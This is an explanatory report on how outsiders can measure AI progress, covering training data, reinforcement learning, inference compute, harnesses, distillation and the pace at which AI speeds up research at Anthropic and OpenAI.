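The most direct method is to train a fixed small model on a sample of the developer's data and compare its scores with those of the same model trained on a reference corpus. This would be cheap, even though an evaluator would need several runs to tune the model and average out noise. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes about seven hours on one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, which costs about $14 at $2 an hour. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, reports that model developers already do something similar, testing purchased data in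 ablations and dropping suppliers whose data turn out to be a mess.

A small model may do better with a strict filter that would hurt a large model, as in Sedova and colleagues' runs. It will also probably fail advanced tasks whatever data it trains on, so it can't show how data affects performance on them. Sampling also hides repetition. If a developer shows its model the best documents 16 times, a random 1 per cent sample of the training stream will contain most of those documents only once or not at all. To keep the same degree of repetition, Liu and colleagues shrank the source corpus first and then built each training mixture from it. An evaluator would have to do the same, using the developer's own mixing proportions.

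Counting unique tokens and repetitions would help with that problem. An evaluator could see, for example, that a dataset of 20 trillion tokens contained only 5 trillion unique ones. The count depends on how strictly the developer defines a duplicate, and it doesn't measure the text's quality. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends that researchers also report how they selected, filtered and deduplicated their tokens.

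The shares of synthetic and purchased data would show a change of strategy. If synthetic text rose from 5 to 40 per cent of a developer's mixture, an evaluator would have good reason to ask which model wrote it and for what purpose. But a share doesn't measure quality, and it can miss AI-written web pages that the developer doesn't recognise. The categories also overlap. Huxiu relays reports of suppliers getting experts to vouch for synthetic data, so some data bought as human-made may be partly synthetic.

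Spending is the easiest of these to audit, and a sudden rise in one area, such as biology, could be an early sign of what a developer wants its next model to do. But spending figures would leave out data that the developer makes itself or collects from its users, and improvements in filtering. Prices vary too. According to Huxiu, a record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan and a full record of a work task for about 10,000, so a developer could double its spending by buying more expensive records without getting twice the benefit.

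## What do post-training, inference compute and distillation add?

A developer can make an existing model more capable without pre-training a new one. The developer can train the model further with reinforcement learning, let it reason for longer, connect it to tools, or train it on a stronger model's answers. An outsider who tracks only the largest pre-training runs will miss all of these improvements.

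Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in 2023 and estimated the compute-equivalent gain from each. They searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. In one case, a model with about 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the technique was worth at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

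| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute (share of original training) | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting it to work step by step | Over 9 on several tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
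| An agent that tests and revises its own code | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Training on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a 20-fold increase would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

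These figures are out of date, and they were rough to begin with. Researchers tend to publish results from the tests where their technique does best. A huge gain can also mean that extra pre-training hardly helps on that test, which may be why one estimate for a maths benchmark was 1.2 million. Current reasoning models already work step by step, so the old gain from that technique cannot be added to a new model's score.

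### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning has grown greatly since that survey. On checkable tasks, a program scores the model's work, for example by comparing its answer with the correct one or running its code. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance rises with the compute used for this training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

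In the paper's standard setup, a model with 8 billion parameters attempts each of 48 maths problems 16 times. The training program compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem, then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

The results followed an S-shaped curve:

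R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the limit that R approaches as compute grows, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

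Many common changes of method, such as how the program averages errors across attempts, mainly affected the steepness. But using a more precise number format for the model's final calculation raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, so a developer that compared the two settings using short runs would have chosen the worse one.

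Changes that raise a method's ceiling are hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain. If the ceiling is 0.52, no amount of additional reinforcement learning with that method will take the model to 0.60, so a change that does would have an infinite multiplier. This supports Steven Byrnes's view, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that gains from reinforcement learning don't really belong in a measure of efficiency.

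Pre-training still matters, because a better starting model can also reach a higher maximum performance through reinforcement learning. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues focused on maths and tested their models mainly on problems like those in the training set, so their curves may not describe other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures that focus heavily on programming and maths, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

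### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning?

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the model's pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

By 2026, post-training's share of compute was apparently much higher for at least one product. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post, reports that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. The post concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at the leading laboratories in general. One specialised coding model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and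 Anson Ho wrote in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend.

The share also depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, where they spend much of their time generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that spent equal chip-hours on the two stages would have done only a third of its arithmetic in reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, measured chip utilisation at each training stage of the small model and used the results to estimate the large model's compute.

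Counting the arithmetic operations directly avoids the problem. Generating a token and then training on it takes eight operations per parameter. Some methods also run a fixed reference copy of the model on each attempt to limit how far the trained model drifts from it, which adds two more, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

Suppose a developer has pre-trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At eight operations per parameter per token, reinforcement learning would use as much compute once the model had generated 7.5 trillion tokens, or more than 500 million attempts of 14,000 tokens each.

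A model may learn relatively little from each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, stresses that reinforcement learning provides much less information per unit of compute than pre-training. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may get a single score for an attempt of 14,000 tokens. Developers accept this inefficiency because reinforcement learning teaches skills that predicting text doesn't teach well.

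### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the combined value of reasoning training and longer reasoning. They fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much pre-training compute would match o1's score, then compared that with the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1. Across three science and maths benchmarks, and in a similar comparison of two Claude models, the gains were equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

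Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold total gain would combine a factor of roughly 3 from each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers. The comparison also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

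About 10 per cent of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one that tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken.

Inference compute, unlike training compute, has to be paid for with every answer. The 100-billion-parameter model above uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer and 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write a 20,000-token one. At the longer length, 1.5 billion answers would use as much compute as the pre-training run. Long answers are therefore a large recurring cost for a popular service, but a negligible one for someone who needs the answer to a single difficult problem.

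A user can also use inference compute to make more attempts. In one case that Davidson and colleagues collected, a coding model with 300 million parameters generated a million candidate programs for each problem and beat a 9-billion-parameter model that generated 1,000. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. This works best when there is a way to pick out the right answer, such as running tests on a program.

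### Tools and the software around the model

The software around a model determines what information it receives and retains, and what actions it can take. Software that connects a model to a test is called a harness. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, show how much a harness can affect a model's score. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need.

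*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model itself writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

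| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with no change to its weights. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting, since Astra scored much higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra also cost less to run in the Provider Adapter at every reasoning setting.

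OpenAI had described the likely reason two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a large effect too.

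TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That like-for-like improvement is still very large, but the rest of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. To measure what a customer could do with Astra, an evaluator should use the features that customers get, and probably add tools as well. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games.

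### A worked case of distillation

Distillation can make a capable model appear to need little training compute. Davidson and colleagues examined one example, a 2023 model called Orca. Its developers started with a 13-billion-parameter model whose pre-training on 1 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10²² FLOP. They collected detailed answers to about 6 million questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and trained their model on them four times. If each example was about 1,000 tokens long, this took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 2.5 per cent of the pre-training compute.

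Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT used about 10 times as much training compute as Orca (plausible range 4 to 24). The comparison is rough because the two models also differed in architecture and data.

Those two figures leave out the compute used to train Orca's teachers, so an outsider who saw only them might conclude that training methods had become ten times as efficient. GPT-4, one of the teachers, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 250 times Orca's own total. Nobody could have trained Orca this way before a model like GPT-4 existed. Whether a regulator should add the teacher's compute to the student's is a separate accounting question.

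DistilBERT, an older and simpler example in Ho's essay for Epoch AI, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the compute. A company starting from nothing would have had to train both models, using 103 per cent of the teacher's compute, while a company that could download the teacher would have needed only the 3 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is therefore useful for judging how little compute others need to follow a leader, but not how little the leader could have used to get there.

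Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it can't by itself improve the best model in the world.

### Greater capability or lower cost?

A technique can let a model do something new or let it do the same thing with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this distinction to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, while efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Treating the two as one quantity implies that enough copies of a weak model could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this as implausible as the idea that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

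Distillation mainly lowers costs. Orca, for example, learned from models that were already more capable. Reinforcement learning can both lower costs and add capability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, doing so often seems more efficient than additional reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. Tools can add capability too, since a language model can't operate laboratory equipment it isn't connected to, however long it reasons.

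The cost of frontier performance can rise even as the cost of matching earlier performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, through competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. But much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. At that rate of decline, a task that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it would cost $10 to $40 two years later. For a dangerous task, the first success shows that the harm is possible, and the falling price determines how many people could afford to cause it.

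### What a test result covers

A test result therefore applies only to a particular version of a model, used with particular tools and a particular inference budget. A report of the result has to identify the model's post-training, because a developer can change a model's behaviour considerably without changing its pre-trained base. It also has to give settings such as whether the harness keeps the model's reasoning, because a reader who knew only that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent would badly underestimate what it could do with OpenAI's own software.

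The budget should cover the number of attempts as well as the length of each. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1 per cent of independent attempts, an evaluator who runs it once will almost certainly record a failure, but someone who runs it 100 times and can recognise success has a 63 per cent chance of at least one working result.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best available enhancements and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model's capabilities become concerning. They give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time.

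Even a careful test result can go out of date while the weights stay the same. A customer can write a better harness, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them for a small fraction of the original training cost. Prices can also fall. Suppose an evaluator stopped testing at $100 per task because few attackers would pay more. If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 over the following year, $100 would buy what had cost $500 to $1,000 at the time of the test.

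## How much research goes into each new model, and how much of it does AI do?

Better training methods come from research, which depends on researchers, compute for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that write code and run experiments. A surge in any of these could improve training methods well before outsiders can test a finished model. But developers publish little about what they spend on research, and their figures on how much of it AI does are hard to compare.

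### What developers spend on research

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, roughly $500 million of $5 billion, went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. Other studies found similar ratios at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

Experimental compute moves easily between projects. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent over the following week, but greater use for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The total hardly changed, so tracking Astra alone would have greatly overstated the decline in research.

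Epoch AI estimates that total staff at leading developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 each year between 2023 and 2025. These figures include salespeople and lawyers, so research teams may have grown at a different rate. A 2024 study attributed about a third of the cost of developing models to researchers' salaries. That share may have fallen since then, unless pay has also risen quickly, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 each year, faster than most estimates of staff growth.

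There is no public figure for how much compute developers use to run AI systems as researchers. OpenAI has disclosed only a growth rate, reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.2 to 20 per cent.

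OpenAI later reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices it charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If the average were $2,000, every 1,000 researchers would use $500 million of inference over 250 working days. The cost to OpenAI would be lower, because its prices presumably include a profit margin, but it would no longer be trivial compared with the $9 billion that Epoch estimated OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2025.

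### The return to research

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much progress a developer gets from a given growth in research. They define the return to research as:

return = g_A / g_R

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which Anson Ho calls software progress, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. With a return of 1, efficiency can keep growing by 1 per cent a month if research effort grows at the same rate. With a return of 0.5, effort has to grow by 2 per cent a month for the same result. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research, because people find the easier ideas first.

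Research effort combines several inputs, so Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

L stands for researchers, E for experimental compute and K for inference compute used in research. Each S is a share of spending and each g is a growth rate. The spending shares serve as weights because a developer trying to get the most from its budget will keep moving money towards whichever input helps most. Once it has done so, a 1 per cent increase in an input that takes 30 per cent of spending should add about 0.3 per cent to research effort. If the developer misjudges what helps, the weights will reflect that mistake.

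Take an invented developer with these figures:

| Input | Share of research spending | Growth over the year | Contribution to growth in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | 60% | 3 times | 3^0.6 = 1.93 |
| Researchers | 30% | 2 times | 2^0.3 = 1.23 |
| Inference compute for research | 10% | 10 times | 10^0.1 = 1.26 |
| **Research effort** | **100%** | | **3.0 times** |

The growth rates in the formula are logarithms, so the contributions multiply. If algorithmic efficiency also triples over the year, the return to research is 1.

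Suppose that a year later inference takes 30 per cent of spending, experiments 45 per cent and researchers 25 per cent, and that each input grows as fast as before. Research effort then grows 3.9 times. If efficiency still triples, the return falls to 0.81. An outsider with no figures for inference would use only researchers and experiments, calculate a return of about 1.15 in both years, and wrongly conclude that research was as productive as before.

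Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating g_R by subtracting the rise in input prices from the growth in total research spending. This avoids counting researchers and chips, but no existing price index fits the mix of computing power, which gets cheaper quickly, and labor, which does not.

The formula also assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues think this is reasonable for the past but don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up research substantially, which is when an accurate figure would be most useful.

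### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in human researchers, compute or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

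return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

They set the first quantity at 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They set the third at 6.5 because ECI rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 6.5 points for each factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that efficiency gains have the same effect. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

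At that threshold, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, which doubles research effort, and that is enough to double efficiency again. If each point increases research effort by less, each round adds less than the last.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with that model, said Claude made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold.

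Small changes to the assumptions can reverse this result, as these recalculations show:

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10 times a year, as Anson Ho guesses | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 3.9 times a year, as in the second year of the example | 19% | 9% |
| Engineers are really only twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
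| Only human labour, a third of research spending, becomes 4 times as productive | 15% | 3% |
| Half the fourfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came in the last 4 of the 16 points | 15% | Over 17% in those 4 points |

The paper says the fourfold figure is probably much too high, which makes its conclusion more cautious. But it also says the gain per point is probably rising, and a two-year average would hide a recent jump. The estimate pairs a survey about one group of models with the ECI score of another. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over those two years as a whole, but very weak evidence about late 2026.

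Tadepalli uses a different model, in which the returns to AI's efficiency and to its capability must both exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, with the number of chips fixed. The capability return is the equivalent figure for the limit on research set by tasks that only humans can do. Both conditions are needed because even a vast number of AI researchers would have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and AI that could do almost everything would achieve little with too few chips to run it.

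Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of simulations, but that share ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about that growth rate affected the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. The 49 per cent figure may be too high because the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which could slow research however many AI researchers a developer ran.

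### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

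Claude also did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If that model overrated Claude's contribution, the 26 per cent figure would be too high, but the rise since February would still be informative if the bias was consistent.

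Part of the rise may come from where the scale's thresholds fall. If many tasks were already close to AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all to that level within a few months. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Faster work on the tasks where Claude collaborates could add more, but the index doesn't show how much.

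OpenAI measured working time and found that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

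Success rates for OpenAI's agents generally rose between January and July, counting only tasks whose outcome an AI classifier could determine. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

Hours of agent time can be a poor guide to how much work was done. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by individual Anthropic employees were working 6 times as many hours as the employees. But the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per human hour. Anthropic's figure also can't be compared with OpenAI's 3.1, because it includes employees who aren't researchers.

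In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging such effects accurately. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge 8 times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But a company as a whole may not speed up as much, since its researchers may all be waiting for the same chips. OpenAI similarly says of its own figures that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

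None of these figures can be used directly in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, which requires the share of research spending that goes to inference and the effect of more capable models on total research effort. Neither company has published either one.

### Is Anthropic's progress speeding up?

Another approach is to measure how fast models are improving, then ask how much of any change is due to AI. Anthropic tried this before any outsider did, and did not report a doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Its estimate in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

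On 5 November, METR published a higher estimate after working inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and internal data about compute, training and unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

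Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders couldn't have made the same calculation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, notes that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, software must have improved much faster. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, and its software efficiency grew threefold a year before October 2025. At Cunningham and colleagues' slope, compute would have added 9 ECI points a year and software 7. Accelerating to 1.9 times the old pace would raise the total from 16 points a year to about 31. Compute would still add only 9, so software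 would have to add almost 22, which would require efficiency to grow about 28-fold a year.

That is well above Ho's guess of 10 times a year for the industry, though some of it may come from longer reasoning rather than better training methods. METR warns that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. It also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the AI news site Bot Mutiny. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which gives efficiency growth of about 8 times a year by the same calculation.

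The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain, but METR guesses it is about 80 per cent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

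Readers can't check most of the stronger evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the report's headline finding. In her view, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

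Even if AI did double the pace, the acceleration might not be self-sustaining. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and contributes little on its own. The pace also rose while the company was expanding its use of AI, so it is unclear what would have happened with fixed resources. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

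## Could an evaluator predict capability from the inputs?

The slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e in effective compute, gives a simple rule for turning growth in the inputs into a forecast:

gain in ECI points = 6.5 × ln(growth in training compute × growth in software efficiency)

A tenfold increase is therefore worth about 15 points, whichever input it comes from:

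| Training compute | Software efficiency | Calculation | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | 6.5 × (2.30 + 0) | 15 |
| Unchanged | 10 times | 6.5 × (0 + 2.30) | 15 |
| 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 6.5 × (1.15 + 1.15) | 15 |

An evaluator who saw only the 15-point gain couldn't tell these cases apart, yet they can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose two developers each raise their effective compute 12-fold in a year and gain 16 points. The first uses 4 times as much compute and makes its software 3 times as efficient. The second uses 1.2 times as much compute and makes its software 10 times as efficient. If a chip shortage then freezes both developers' training compute, but each developer's software keeps improving at its earlier pace, the first will gain 7 points in the following year and the second 15.

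Even this forecast assumes that software gains don't depend on scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. Better software then helps only until A catches up with T, so a developer that stopped adding compute would eventually stop gaining capability, even if its software kept improving.

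The slope of 6.5 is uncertain too. It comes from a regression across models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the slope may include some of the gains from software. Ho and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring slopes within families of Llama models. Converted to the ECI's scale, those slopes average roughly 4 to 5, which makes a tenfold increase in compute worth 9 to 11 points. An evaluator who assumed 15 points when the true figure was 10 would overestimate the effect by half.

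### How accurate are the forecasts?

Forecasts tend to work best between models that share a training recipe and are close in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, tested how well models trained with less compute predicted the benchmark success rate of the one trained with the most. The forecasts were useful if at least some of the lower-compute models used about a hundredth of the target's compute or more. When all of them used less than that, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. The relationship that Whitfill and colleagues found between compute and time horizon held over a longer range, about four orders of magnitude, though the fit wasn't perfect.

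Developers can also use the early stages of a training run to forecast how the model will perform at the end. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated proxy measurements that follow a simple curve during training. In post-training, it forecast these measurements at nearly twice the compute with an average error of 3.8 per cent of their range. The measurements ranked versions of the model in much the same order as test accuracy did (a correlation of 0.84), but even an accurate forecast of them predicts test accuracy imperfectly.

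An outside evaluator rarely has a developer's small models or unfinished runs, so they have to compare finished models from different companies. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting capability from such comparisons, using 38 models. Each method was fitted to earlier models and then used either training compute or release date to predict the benchmark scores of the best later ones. Four of the methods first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on which answers users prefer or a combined score from several benchmarks.

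| Intermediate measure | Typical error from compute (percentage points) | Typical error from release date (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| User-preference rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used the release date, probably because the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Compute was also at a disadvantage because the figures covered only pre-training. But a forecast based on dates assumes that the inputs will keep growing as before, so it would miss a slowdown in chip supply until it showed in new models' scores. The errors are also noisy, because few models in each test were at the frontier. In a separate test that covered all the models, compute predicted scores better than release date did, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6.

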